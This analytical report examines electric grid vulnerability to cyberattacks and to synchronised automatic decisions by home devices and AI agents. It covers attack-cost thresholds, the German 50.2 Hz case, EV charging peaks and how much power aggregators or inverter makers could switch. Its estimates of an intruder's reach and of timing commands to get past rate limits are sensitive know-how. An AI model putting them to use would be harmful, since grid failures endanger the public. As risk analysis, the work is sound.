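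Iranian hackers shut down a small British power plant for several days in 2026 but did little damage, according to *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, a Washington Free Beacon commentary. Losing one small plant is well within what the N-1 rule requires a grid to survive. The United States had avoided a large-scale grid breach as of March, according to *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026), although a senior energy official warned that the threat was growing.

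GovAI considered two ways to cause $100 billion in damage. An attacker could physically damage critical equipment, or trigger a cascading blackout and then keep the power off. GovAI found no single technical barrier that would stop either plan. The main obstacle is coordination, because the attacker would need many different skills and would have to use them on dozens or even hundreds of targets. For comparison, experts told E&E News (*Hacking for real damage still takes 'boutique' touch*) that the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's grid took a team of at least 20 people.

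An older insurance scenario from Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge gives a similar idea of the work an attack would take. SecurityWeek reports that in the scenario, attackers damage 50 generators and black out 15 states and Washington, DC. The outage affects 93 million people, close to GovAI's figure, but the estimated cost is far higher, from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. For a similar number of people affected, the cost can vary several-fold depending on how long the power stays off and what breaks in the meantime.

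GovAI considers a $10 billion attack qualitatively easier, and the blackout of August 2003 suggests why. Shekari and colleagues cite an estimate that it cost between $4.5 billion and $8.2 billion. An attacker who set off one cascade of that size would cause close to $10 billion in damage, especially at today's prices, without having to obstruct repair crews for a week.

Commercial estimates for attacks on grid batteries fall in the same range or above it. Batteries International reports modelling by a security firm in which hijacking about 400 battery installations causes a nationwide outage in Britain, costing £2 billion to £10 billion. The equivalent range for Texas is $12 billion to $65 billion. Security firms have an interest in large estimates, but even the lowest figures here are serious.

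GovAI therefore argues that AI companies and governments should not use the $100 billion scenario as the threshold for imposing costly safeguards designed for it. An AI system that let low-skilled attackers cause that much damage would probably create worse dangers in other fields first. The most capable states may already be able to mount such an attack, but fear of retaliation seems to restrain them outside wartime. The $10 billion scenario may be a more useful warning threshold.

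### Whether AI loosens the limit on coordination

Coordination depends largely on skilled labour, which AI agents increasingly supply. But at the start of 2026, the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Bengio (2026), concluded that AI systems still could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without human help, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and failed to recover from simple errors. In the same month, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) warned that faster AI had brought the world closer to an attack that could black out cities.

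The finding from February is now a poor guide to what agents can do. By December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work in large teams. Such teams should make it easier to keep track of a hundred separate intrusions. GovAI's limit is therefore probably less restrictive now, though nobody has measured by how much.

The extra labour from AI agents would not remove every obstacle to an attack. Each plant has its own equipment, and an attacker can rarely rehearse on it. A mistake at one site may alert the operators of all the others. More agents also create more activity for defenders to notice, and the defenders have AI agents too.

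Home devices complicate GovAI's argument because a single command from an aggregator or a manufacturer's cloud can reach every connected device at once, so an attacker would not have to coordinate break-ins at dozens of plants. This could help an attacker start a blackout, but it would be much less useful for keeping one going. Devices in a blacked-out neighbourhood cannot draw power until supply returns, which is why Soltan and colleagues worried about attacks during a restart. Over several days, however, the manufacturer could shut down its control service, or operators could reconnect the affected areas last. A week-long outage would probably require damaged equipment or continued access to the grid's own controls.

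A blackout's length would also depend on how well the defenders work together. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* finds that the US government needs to get better at handling even smaller attacks, particularly at coordinating between agencies. Slow recovery could make a $10 billion blackout much more expensive, even if the attacker did nothing more.

### Automated devices that steady the grid

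In the test where demand rose 10%, relays began disconnecting customers two and a half seconds after the attack. No control room could have identified the problem and responded that quickly, so only an automatic response could have kept those customers connected.

Batteries and flexible appliances can respond to a fall in grid frequency without waiting for an instruction from a control centre. A battery's inverter, the electronics that turn its direct current into alternating current, can measure the frequency where it is connected and supply more power as the frequency falls. A car charger can respond by pausing.

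Huang and colleagues found that disconnecting 5% of demand, or about 4.1 GW, was enough to stop the fall in frequency. If batteries and chargers had together supplied or stopped drawing 4.1 GW within about two seconds, they could in principle have stopped the fall without cutting power to any homes.

The test with a 30% fall in demand also supports quick automatic action. Within seconds, relays disconnected a quarter of all generation, much of it from wind farms, and frequency returned to nearly 60 Hz. In the opposite test, where demand rose, gradual load shedding left regions at different frequencies. Huang and colleagues concluded that one large, fast response restored frequency better than several smaller steps. They also saw an advantage in disconnecting wind farms first, because the grid then keeps the inertia of its spinning generators.

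CSIS makes a broader case for automation, mostly about preventing trouble before those first seconds. AI can forecast demand for a single neighbourhood or building, which helps operators schedule the right reserves. It can also spot faults in noisy data and predict storm damage well enough for utilities to trim trees and send out crews in advance. CSIS adds that data centres can move some of their computing to another time or place when the grid is under strain, and cites an estimate that up to 100 GW of them could connect with little additional generation if they were this flexible.

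Virtual power plants may be the largest resource for balancing the grid. CSIS cites a US Department of Energy projection that they could meet 10–20% of peak demand by 2030, and argues that only recent advances in AI make it possible to coordinate so many small devices in real time. Only the part of this capacity that responds within seconds would help against a sudden attack. A fleet of devices large enough to cancel a 10% disturbance is also large enough to cause one, so an attacker who controlled the fleet could create the disturbance and also deprive the grid of the remedy.

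Automation can also use up the spare capacity that protects the grid. CSIS recommends AI tools that adjust each power line's limit to the weather, since a line can safely carry more on a cool or windy day. Congested lines cost the United States more than $20 billion a year, which is a strong reason to use these tools. They can also make the grid safer by lowering limits on hot, still days. But operators who routinely run lines closer to their true limits have less room for a surprise, as in the 2008 Polish model.

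CSIS makes its support conditional on common standards for judging AI tools, trials on simulated copies of the grid before wider use, backup systems in case the AI fails, and human oversight of critical decisions. It warns that a badly trained model could make the grid less reliable, and that operators find it hard to check the output of a system whose reasoning they can't see. It is also hard for people to oversee a response that has to come within two seconds, so in practice they would have to set limits in advance and let the equipment act within them.

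AI adoption on the US grid has been slow. CSIS cites a Federation of American Scientists study that identified 12 valuable uses of AI on the grid, and even the most mature were not in use at scale in the United States. The rules may change before AI is widely used. Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, a sceptical post from February 2026, describes grid security specialists discussing how, rather than whether, to let AI into the systems covered by North America's mandatory security standards. These include the control centres that balance supply and demand.

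## The case that accidents from matching automatic decisions are the larger danger

In November 2006, equipment that was following its settings brought parts of Europe's grid close to collapse, whereas nobody is known to have blacked out a grid by hijacking household devices. The incident is among the best evidence for the view that attackers are a smaller danger than devices or AI agents all making the same reasonable decision at once. A shared setting is already inside every device, so it can cause trouble whenever conditions are right, without anyone having to break in.

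### Perrow's two conditions

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually produce serious accidents however careful their operators are. Their interactions are complex, meaning that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack and no easy way to pause. In a system with both properties, small faults can combine faster than anyone can understand them. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people have time to sort out odd combinations of small failures. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough for engineers to foresee how it might fail.

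A home on its own barely meets either condition. A tank of hot water holds its heat for hours, and a car plugged in at seven in the evening only has to be ready by morning. But this flexibility in timing also lets a tariff or an AI assistant shift thousands of heaters and chargers to the same moment without their owners minding.

Cloud services clearly meet the first condition, because customers rarely know what else their provider depends on. Lichfield (2025), in *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, traces the internet outages of October and November 2025 to minor bugs at major providers that many of the biggest online services relied on. How tightly cloud services are coupled is harder to judge, since some work can wait in a queue or move to another provider.

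Grids are tightly coupled, because protective relays act within seconds. Perrow placed them among the simpler systems, which was reasonable when most power came from relatively few large stations. Millions of small generators and flexible appliances have since made grids more complex. Europe's transmission operators surveyed the settings of small generators for ENTSO-E's *Assessment of the System Security with Respect to Disconnection Rules* (2012) and had trouble collecting consistent data even on how much equipment there was.

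Perrow offered no agreed way to measure either condition. His theory can help engineers find weak points, but not estimate how likely an accident is.

### The German 50.2 Hz problem

Until 2011, German rules required solar installations on low-voltage networks to disconnect when grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This made sense for a single rooftop, because disconnecting a generator helps lower a high frequency. Local network companies had developed such rules for networks built to serve consumers, and a few solar panels made no difference to the continental grid.

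Then Germany installed many solar panels. According to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry (BMWi), about 9 GW of solar capacity could have shut down abruptly on a sunny day, while the reserve for the whole European grid could cover at most 3 GW. ENTSO-E's figure for German capacity with the 50.2 Hz setting was higher, at 14 GW.

The accident would have started with some other fault that left part of the grid with too much power. Once frequency passed 50.2 Hz, the inverters would all have disconnected, turning the surplus into a large shortage. Frequency would then have fallen, possibly to a second shared setting of 49.5 Hz. BMWi reports that 27 GW of generating capacity, including wind farms and small hydroelectric plants, would have disconnected at that point. Operators could then no longer have stabilised the grid, even though no generator had malfunctioned.

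Europe had already seen a smaller version on 4 November 2006, when the continental grid split into three areas. One had too much power, and its frequency rose above 50.2 Hz. Wind farms there repeatedly disconnected and reconnected outside the operators' control, which ENTSO-E gives as the reason some areas came close to collapse. In an area with too little power, frequency fell to about 49 Hz and relays cut off nearly 19 GW of demand. ENTSO-E judged that the same event would have ended in a total blackout with the solar capacity of 2012. The wind farms' settings made the emergency worse but didn't cause the split.

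The repair was slow because technicians had to visit most sites. *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), a presentation of joint work by network operators and the solar industry, proposed retrofitting about 315,000 installations over three years at a cost of €65–175 million, or about €200–550 each. Rooftop systems of up to 10 kW were exempt. The German government made the retrofit compulsory, and new installations had followed better rules since 2011.

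The new rules replaced the single cut-off with a graded response, in which an inverter gradually reduces its output as frequency rises, so the surplus shrinks without suddenly becoming a shortage. The plan gave this response to about a third of the older installations. The rest kept a simple cut-off, but at different frequencies for different types of inverter. For example, if 5 GW of panels had cut-offs spread evenly across a 1 Hz band, each 0.1 Hz rise would remove 500 MW, which the European reserve could easily cover. Installations also had to wait 30 or 60 seconds before reconnecting.

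### Thermostats and chargers that start together

Heaters or air conditioners in many homes can end up switching on and off together. A thermostat switches a heater on when the room cools to a lower limit and off when it reaches an upper one. Different homes are normally at different points in this cycle, so their combined demand is fairly steady. If a company raises every target temperature by a degree, many heaters start at once, reach the new upper limit at similar times and switch off together. *Efficient Desynchronization of Thermostatically Controlled Loads* (Bendtsen and Sridharan, 2013) describes these swings in demand and proposes a way for each unit to desynchronize without communicating with the others.

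Default schedules have a slower effect. Lee and Zhang, of Cornell University, studied data that owners of Ecobee smart thermostats had agreed to share. Utility Dive reported that they found a daily average morning peak in heating demand 40% higher than earlier estimates. The thermostats automatically lowered the temperature at night, and then many heating systems had to reheat homes at about the same time.

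Zhang told Utility Dive that exact synchronisation is the easier problem. Heat pumps in Cornell's graduate housing start after a random delay, which prevents a surge. But a delay of a few minutes does little to reduce a peak that lasts all morning because everyone wants a warm house by breakfast. Zhang did not consider this a problem yet, since few homes had heat pumps, but recommended much better insulation before they become common.

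Car charging shows the effect more sharply, because many tariffs become cheaper at a fixed minute. The US Department of Energy found a pronounced charging spike in San Diego after midnight, when the cheap rate began. In Britain, *The emerging EV overnight demand peak* (Rowland) examined a week of smart-meter data from 854 homes in November 2024. About 48% had an electric vehicle and a home charger, compared with about 3% of homes nationally. Demand in the homes with cars jumped at 00:30, when one supplier's cheap rate began, and dropped at 05:30, when that rate ended. At around 50% ownership, the overnight peak was twice the early-evening peak.

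Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025), in *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, fed charging data from 96 real homes into simulations of two local networks. An aggregator scheduled the charging to suit household tariffs, without information about the load on local transformers. A new demand peak appeared at about 01:00. Once more than 30% of homes had an EV, this peak consistently exceeded the evening one, and at higher levels of ownership it was 2.4 to 4 times as large. The threshold was the same wherever the EVs were on the network, so timing mattered more than location. The transformer overloads occurred only in the simulations.

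### From 4 MW a minute to 700 MW at once

Suppose 100,000 homes each have a 7 kW car charger, and each car needs two hours to charge. If the homes start charging at random moments over three hours, demand rises by about 4 MW a minute and peaks at around 470 MW, because the first cars finish before the last ones start. If the homes' AI assistants all start charging at the same moment, demand jumps by 700 MW at once and falls by the same amount two hours later.

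A jump of that size would not black out a large grid. In the 2019 simulations by Huang and colleagues, a slightly larger jump on an 82 GW grid triggered no protection. Reaching Europe's 3 GW reserve would take nearly 430,000 chargers starting together. A smaller grid, or one that had just lost a power station, could absorb less.

Random starts are safe because independent choices mostly cancel out. If each of N chargers has a probability p of running at a given moment, and any two chargers' decisions have a correlation of r, the typical swing in the number running is:

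Standard deviation = √(N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × r])

With 100,000 chargers and a 10% chance that each is running, average demand is 70 MW. When the chargers' decisions are independent, demand typically differs from that average by less than 1 MW. A correlation of 0.01 between their decisions increases the typical swing to about 21 MW. At a correlation of 1, demand is either zero or 700 MW. A shared price, forecast or model raises the correlation, even if the chargers don't communicate with each other.

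If every car charger is set to run when electricity is cheapest, they all run in the same hour. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of this effect and found that almost all reported a new peak in demand. But 34 of the 38 simulations among them treated electricity prices as fixed. In reality, if millions of cars charge in a cheap hour, the extra demand raises the price in that hour, and it becomes cheaper to charge some of them in another.

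Hirth simulated 100 German households, half of them with an electric car whose charging responded to prices. With fixed prices, the local peak rose by 260%, after allowing for the extra electricity the cars used. When prices reacted to demand, it rose by 5%. This is a strong counterargument to studies that predict huge new peaks, but it depends on conditions that may not hold. Hirth assumed that electricity retailers correctly anticipate how customers will respond, and noted anecdotal evidence that today's retailers do not. When the cars were concentrated in a quarter of local networks, the peak there rose by about three-quarters even with prices that reacted. A tariff that always becomes cheap at 00:30 does not react to demand on the night. The main simulation used hourly steps, which are too coarse to show whether chargers start in the same second.

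In Texas and the United Kingdom, some users pay a charge based on how much electricity they use when the whole system's demand is highest, so they try to predict that period and shift their demand to other times. *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets* (2026) simulated five large users averaging 1,000 MW each. When each could use up to 1,500 or 1,800 MW, their adjustments lowered the peak. When the limit was 1,200 MW, the final peak could be higher than before, apparently because they all moved demand into the same new period. *Playing with Peaks* (2025) also found that this kind of charge can produce larger peaks when users have to rely on uncertain forecasts.

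AI agents could add a newer source of correlation, because copies of one model tend to interpret a message in the same way. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested this with 50 agents running on the same small GPT model. Each day, every agent chose between two identical roads, each of which became slower as more agents used it. When the agents split evenly, the average journey took 60 minutes.

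| Daily message to the agents | What the agents did | Average journey |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nearly all changed roads every day | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times | Many changed roads, in smaller swings | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded | Stayed fairly evenly split | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that others may follow it | About 96% used the same road | 95 minutes |

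The warning made the agents avoid a nearly empty road, although any one of them could have saved over an hour by taking it. Groups of 20 people who received the same message kept splitting almost evenly, with some regularly following the tip and others regularly avoiding it.

The result varied between models. Claude Haiku and Gemini agents shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road, while agents using a newer GPT model at its default settings crowded onto one road even without the warning. Ezaki and colleagues had also asked every agent to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to second-guess the tip. The experiment concerned traffic, and a charging assistant would have many more hours to choose from than these agents had roads. Still, the experiment shows that telling agents about likely crowding can cause crowding.

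Matching decisions can also leave capacity idle. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents with correct information about a service underused it. If a large group of devices on a grid all held back, demand would fall suddenly.

Mixing different models may not solve the problem. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that diversity and learning increased overload when capacity was scarce, though the experiment had only seven agents running very small models. The agents that performed best under scarcity were identical, but each chose independently at random, with the odds adjusted to the available capacity, much like a charger with a well-chosen random delay. Identical agents that learned from experience did worst. These findings suggest that independent choices are better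 than identical ones, whether or not the agents run the same model.

### Warnings about AI agents in critical infrastructure

The journalist Gideon Lichfield argues that the main risk from AI agents is a cascade among millions or billions of them, "each doing exactly what it's meant to". He makes the argument in a Bloomberg article that discusses a book by the security writer Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders.

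The article opens with a fictional disaster in 2028. A bug takes down a cloud provider, and its customers' agents automatically order servers elsewhere. Agents at the other providers mistake the rush for an attack and restrict access. Companies switch to their own servers, electricity demand jumps, and agents at power utilities impose rolling blackouts. Driverless cars lose their connections and pull over, blocking ambulances.

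The early steps are plausible because automatic failover and automatic attack detection already exist. The electrical step is less plausible, because moving computing from one building to another may shift demand around the grid without adding much to the total, and most control rooms have not given AI the authority to disconnect customers. Lichfield presents the story as an illustration and accepts that experts could dispute its details. The story shows how a cascade might spread from one industry to another, but it gives no basis for estimating how likely that is.

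In February, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) predicted that a badly configured AI system will shut down essential national infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. In its example, a model that helps balance a power grid misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and disconnects whole regions. Gartner analyst Wam Voster suggested that the cause could be a well-intentioned engineer, a faulty update script or a misplaced decimal point.

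CybersecAsia, a trade publication, objected that Gartner published the prediction in a press release without disclosing its method, and that security vendors could easily amplify it in their marketing. CybersecAsia did not name the critics it cited, and the experts it quoted run security companies. The objection is still fair, because Gartner's public release gives no probability and no minimum size for a shutdown to count, although Gartner referred clients to a fuller report. The example also assumes that AI already balances grids in real time, whereas most current grid AI forecasts or advises. One badly configured model in a control room would be an accident, but it would not involve many devices making matching decisions, so the forecast gives little support to the argument about home devices.

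### Which peaks operators can plan for

Grid operators deal with large, predictable changes every day. A charging peak that arrives at 00:30 every night is at least as easy to forecast as the surge in demand at half-time in a football match. ENTSO-E found that the daily rise and fall in demand, together with power stations starting and stopping on market schedules, moved European frequency by up to about 0.15 Hz, while losing a cable that was exporting 2,000 MW moved it by about 0.135 Hz. ENTSO-E concluded that even the solar cut-off posed no severe risk in normal operation.

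This is a good answer to most synchronised charging at the national level, especially when demand builds over several minutes. It works less well on a single street, where a network company may know exactly when a new peak will arrive and still have a transformer too small for it. Rowland notes that electric vehicles are spreading faster in some areas than in others.

Daily peaks also show little about a setting that acts only in an emergency. The German inverters gave no sign of trouble while frequency stayed below 50.2 Hz. In December 2011 it drifted up to 50.16 Hz without any fault on the grid, but this was shortly before midnight, when solar panels produce nothing. ENTSO-E warned that a similar drift could occur during the day.

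Software updates can also make demand forecasts wrong, because forecasters learn from past demand. If a company changed how its assistant chooses charging times, homes across a country could charge at different times the next night, and operators would have no earlier data from which to predict the change. Power cuts can synchronise devices too. After a long winter outage, most homes are colder than their thermostats' targets, so their heaters start as soon as supply returns, when the restarting grid is least able to handle a sudden rise in demand.

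## How much power a single controller can switch

An attack or a faulty software update can disturb a grid only if one command changes a lot of electricity use at once. Published fleet sizes can overstate how much power could be switched this way. In June, the home-battery company Sunrun (2026) announced that it, Tesla and the thermostat aggregator Renew Home could together offer data centres 16.8 GW, more than five times the 3 GW reserve for the European grid. But that capacity is spread across the United States, and much of it is heating and cooling that the companies would shift over an hour.

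### Estimating reach

A controller here means any company, intruder or program that can command a fleet of devices. Its reach, the change in power it can cause within seconds, is roughly:

Reach = N × P × a × s

N is the number of devices on one grid and P is the power of each. Their product is the nominal capacity, which companies usually publish. The share of devices that can make the change at a given moment is a, and the share of those that carry out the command within seconds is s.

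A charger with no car attached adds no switchable power, however high its rating. A heater that is already on can't add demand, so *a* depends on whether the controller is raising or lowering demand. Devices that are offline, that check for instructions only every few minutes, or that wait a random time before starting all reduce *s*.

The examples below each use 100,000 devices. The shares are illustrative assumptions rather than measurements, and s is 80% throughout.

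| Device | Nominal capacity | Command | Share able to change | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car charger, 7 kW | 700 MW | Start charging at 10 p.m. | 30% | 168 MW |
| Water heater, 5 kW | 500 MW | Start heating in mid-afternoon | 92% | 368 MW |
| Air conditioner, 1 kW | 100 MW | Stop on a hot afternoon | 60% | 48 MW |
| Home battery, 5 kW | 500 MW | Start supplying power at 7 p.m. | 80% | 320 MW |
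| Rooftop solar, 5 kW | 500 MW | Shut down at midday in summer | 70% | 280 MW |

The earlier figure of 700 MW for the same 100,000 chargers applies only if every home has a plugged-in car that needs charging. A car driven 30 km a day needs about 6 kWh, which takes less than an hour at 7 kW, so on most evenings many cars are already full, and others are away from home.

Water heaters are also idle most of the time. A household that uses 10 kWh of hot water a day runs a 5 kW heater for two hours, or about 8% of the day. Switching off the whole fleet at a random moment would therefore remove only about 32 MW of demand, while switching it on could add more than ten times as much. To add that much, the controller must be able to raise the target temperature, because a heater with a full tank of hot water will otherwise stay off.

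How many air conditioners an attacker can switch on depends mostly on the weather, because many are already running on a hot afternoon. Studies of attacks usually count only the devices that respond, such as the 210,000 air conditioners in the Polish simulation. If 40% of the air conditioners an attacker controlled were idle and 80% of those responded, the attacker would need to control about 650,000 to switch on 210,000.

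A battery can change the balance between supply and demand by more than its nominal capacity. Switching one from charging at 5 kW to supplying 5 kW changes the balance by 10 kW. For solar panels, a is the fraction of rated output they are producing, which is zero at night. A controller can cut their output but can seldom raise it, since they normally produce as much as the sunlight allows.

### What aggregators have delivered

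Home batteries come closest to delivering their nominal capacity. Sunrun (2025) said it could supply 650 MW from 130,000 batteries across the United States, or 5 kW each. The following month, several aggregators ran a scheduled test in California in which more than 100,000 batteries supplied an average of 535 MW for two hours, according to Electrek's *California's grid gets a record power assist*. Sunrun's batteries supplied more than 360 MW of that, and the company now puts its capacity in the state at 425 MW (Sunrun, 2026).

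California's record rose to 745 MW on 6 October 2026. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla Powerwalls supply most of record 745 MW California grid dispatch* that more than 85,000 owners of Tesla's Powerwall battery supplied over 600 MW of it. That is about 7 kW per home, probably because some homes have several batteries or a more powerful model. These events show that an aggregator can move hundreds of megawatts on one grid, but not how much of that power arrived in the first few seconds. Batteries can also charge in advance of a scheduled test.

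Adding up the companies' figures would count some batteries twice. In September's 580 MW event, about 110,000 Powerwalls supplied 517 MW, and Sunrun owned or operated 55% of them. Tesla and Sunrun both announced the October record, and Lambert points out that they were largely counting the same batteries. The overlap also suggests that an intruder might reach the same battery through either company.

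Thermostat fleets are larger but harder to measure. Renew Home, which changed its name to Everyday Electric in October (Martucci, 2026, *Smart thermostat aggregator rebrands, launches 'whole-home' virtual power plant*), manages more than 8 million devices. Most are smart thermostats, according to Latitude Media's *An alternative vision of residential flexibility for data centers*. An earlier Utility Dive brief reported that the company controlled more than 450 MW of load in the Northeast, 650 MW in the Midwest, 750 MW in the West and 1,500 MW in the South, for a total of at least 3.35 GW.

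The June announcement implies a much higher figure. Sunrun and Tesla contribute hundreds of thousands of batteries, which at 5 kW each would supply less than 5 GW, so thermostats would have to provide most of the 16.8 GW. Sunrun says in a footnote that the total uses the batteries' rated capacity and the heating and cooling load the companies could shift for one hour at peak. Both are closer to nominal capacity than to the power a controller could actually switch. Renew Home's regional figures may also have grown since the earlier brief.

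Another comparison suggests that the companies' capacity figures are generous. Heatmap's *Google Bets Big on Virtual Power Plants With 1 Gigawatt Voltus Deal* (2026) reports that Google's recent 1 GW deal with the aggregator Voltus equals nearly 3% of North America's existing virtual power plant capacity. That implies a total of around 35 GW, of which the three companies would hold almost half. More likely, their figures and Heatmap's measure different things.

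Geography further limits a single controller's reach. Utility Dive reported that Sunrun's and Tesla's customers are concentrated in Texas, California and Virginia, which are each on a different main grid. Canary Media's *Tesla, Sunrun, Renew Home team up on massive 16GW virtual power plant* describes the offer as many virtual power plants rather than one. The companies have a little over 300 MW ready to use in Virginia and offer more than 1 GW across the territory of PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and several other states.

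These numbers could grow quickly in some places and slowly in others. In Texas, the power company NRG Energy and Renew Home plan to build nearly 1 GW of capacity from hundreds of thousands of thermostats over a decade, according to The Texas Tribune. Myrén and colleagues used an estimate that Sweden's flexible capacity will rise from 1,747 MW in 2025 to 8,000 MW in 2030, or 31% of the country's forecast demand.

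Most of Sweden's increase would come from outside the home. Plants that make hydrogen with electricity account for 4,400 MW of the 2030 estimate, up from 120 MW in 2025, and large batteries for 1,200 MW. Heat pumps account for 1,300 MW and car chargers for 500 MW. Myrén and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to control all of this capacity, and note that some equipment cannot change its power quickly enough for rapid switching. An attacker who reached only the heat pumps and chargers would control at most 1,800 MW, and less if some were idle or too slow.

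### What inverter manufacturers can reach

A solar manufacturer can have access to far more power than an aggregator does, because it often stays connected, through its cloud service, to every inverter it sells. SolarPower Europe's *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), based on analysis by DNV, estimates that seven manufacturers could each remotely manipulate more than 10 GW in Europe, and 13 could each manipulate more than 5 GW.

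DNV had no direct data on each manufacturer's installed capacity, so it used shipments from 2015 to 2023 and assumed that each company could reach 70% of its equipment. Huawei shipped 114 GW, about a third of the total, followed by Sungrow with 54 GW and SMA with 30 GW. Applying 70% to the published shipment figures gives six manufacturers above 10 GW and 12 above 5 GW. The exact counts are uncertain, but the scale is not in doubt.

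The 70% share is DNV's deliberately low estimate of how many home and small business systems are online, and DNV thinks the true share is above 90%. Other assumptions push the result up. DNV treated any remote access as full control, although many brands restrict it. It also applied the 70% to large solar farms, where manufacturers usually lose direct access once the plant is running but still supply its software updates.

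About 65% of Europe's solar capacity is on rooftops. If Huawei's sales followed that pattern, its direct access would fall from about 80 GW to 52 GW. When panels across Europe were producing half their rated output, 26 GW would be available to switch off. Some of that would be on separate grids, such as Britain's, and some inverters would respond late or not at all. Even so, the remainder could be several times the 3 GW that DNV considers dangerous. This estimate covers only technical access and is not evidence that Huawei would misuse it.

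Bitdefender's *60 Hurts per Second* reports that security researchers found weaknesses in Solarman and Deye management platforms that together managed 195 GW of solar capacity, or 20% of the world's solar output. No one could switch off all 195 GW at once, because the panels are on many separate grids and it is night in much of the world at any moment.

### When one company changed a whole fleet

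The best-documented remote change to a fleet of devices made a grid safer. In 2015, Hawaii had a problem similar to the one caused by Germany's 50.2 Hz rule, because its solar systems had to shut down at the first sign of abnormal voltage or frequency. IEEE Spectrum's *In One Day, 800,000 Microinverters Remotely Retrofitted on Oahu* reports that the manufacturer Enphase and the utility Hawaiian Electric sent new settings to about 800,000 of the island's microinverters, which are small inverters attached to individual panels. The new settings were meant to keep the inverters running through brief disturbances.

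Enphase's remote upgrade took one day and covered about 60% of the island's distributed solar capacity, or up to 140 MW. The company's senior director for strategic initiatives compared this to the output of the state's largest conventional power plant. Enphase said the upgrade covered roughly 25,000 systems, so each supplied about 5 or 6 kW. Working remotely avoided site visits, which Enphase estimated would have cost tens of millions of dollars. Germany's retrofit mostly depended on such visits.

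The Hawaiian update also shows the limits of s. Enphase's cloud service exchanged data with each microinverter every five minutes, so an immediate command might have taken several minutes to reach them all. But each inverter stores a changed setting and then responds to the grid within seconds, without waiting for the cloud. A faulty update could therefore take a day to spread and still cause a sudden, simultaneous response later.

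The second case is disputed. In November 2024, some American owners of solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye found that their equipment had stopped working and showed an error message. Deye told the technology site heise online that only "a few inverters", all in the United States, had displayed the message and that it had not controlled them remotely. According to heise online's *Photovoltaics*, Deye said the inverters regularly check whether they are authorised for use and automatically display the warning when the check fails. Deye said its contracts barred distributors from selling inverters in the United States that lacked US safety certification.

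Other accounts described a wider and more deliberate shutdown. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reported shutdowns in the UK and Pakistan as well as the US, and said only inverters without an internet connection kept working. The American company Sol-Ark, whose products contain Deye hardware, said it had no control over Deye's actions. EG4 Electronics and Luxpowertek (2024), which make and sell competing inverters, called the shutdowns unauthorised and said the on-screen messages referred to exclusivity agreements.

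Offline inverters reportedly kept working, which suggests that the internet connection played some part, but an automatic online check could explain this as well as a human command could. In either case, software from one manufacturer stopped equipment that homeowners had bought and were using. There seems to be no reliable public count of the affected inverters, so it is unclear how many megawatts were shut off.

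### Why most botnets would move little power

Botnets are a poor guide to how much power an attacker could switch. If each of Mirai's 600,000 hijacked cameras, routers and video recorders drew 10 W, the whole network would use 6 MW, about as much as 1,200 water heaters. The earlier figure of 3,000 MW assumed 600,000 water heaters, which each draw 500 times as much as one of those devices.

A million television boxes at 10 W each would also draw only 10 MW. Most are already on, so an attacker could raise their consumption by only a few watts each. Small computers attract botnet operators because their internet connections can flood websites with traffic, which takes very little electricity.

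When a security company announces that criminals have taken over millions of devices, the total is of little use for judging the risk to the grid unless it separates cameras from chargers, batteries and heaters. An intruder could use a hijacked camera to reach a hub or heater on the same home network, but would then have to break into that device too, and most homes with a vulnerable camera do not have a large appliance that can be controlled remotely.

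### What the maker of an AI assistant could command

An AI assistant such as Alexa+ normally acts for one household at a time, but its maker has permission to control devices in many homes and could in principle send the same command to all of them. This would look like many individual requests rather than one command to a fleet.

The manufacturer decides how far that access goes. According to SolarPower Europe, outside services usually connect to solar inverters through an interface that the manufacturer builds, and smart-home services often receive full access to a customer's system. An assistant company may not face this outside check on its own products, such as Google's Nest thermostats or the thermostat Amazon sells.

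Suppose an assistant serves 10 million homes on one grid, and 2% of them have linked a 5 kW water heater. Those 200,000 heaters have a combined nominal capacity of 1,000 MW. If the manufacturers' services accept a total of 1,000 commands a second, the assistant company needs 200 seconds to reach every heater and can add at most 50 MW in the first ten seconds. Most grids would have time to respond to a rise that slow. But if the assistant sends every heater the same start time in advance, they can all start together despite the limit on commands.

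Every number in this example is hypothetical, because the real ones do not appear to be public. Amazon's figure of tens of thousands of compatible devices and services is a count of products, not of homes that have linked a heater, charger or battery. It is also unclear whether Amazon or Google has an internal tool for commanding many homes together, how many employees could use it, and how many commands manufacturers would accept before blocking them.

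## How large a sudden change a grid can absorb

A company or intruder that switches several hundred megawatts at once will cause a power cut only if the grid cannot rebalance supply and demand in time. A short calculation gives a good estimate of that time, which depends on the grid's inertia.

### The first seconds

When demand jumps, the extra power at first comes out of the generators' rotation. A spinning mass stores energy in proportion to the square of its speed, so a generator that loses 1% of its speed has given up about 2% of its energy. This relation gives the initial rate at which frequency changes:

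Rate of frequency change = P × f / (2 × E)

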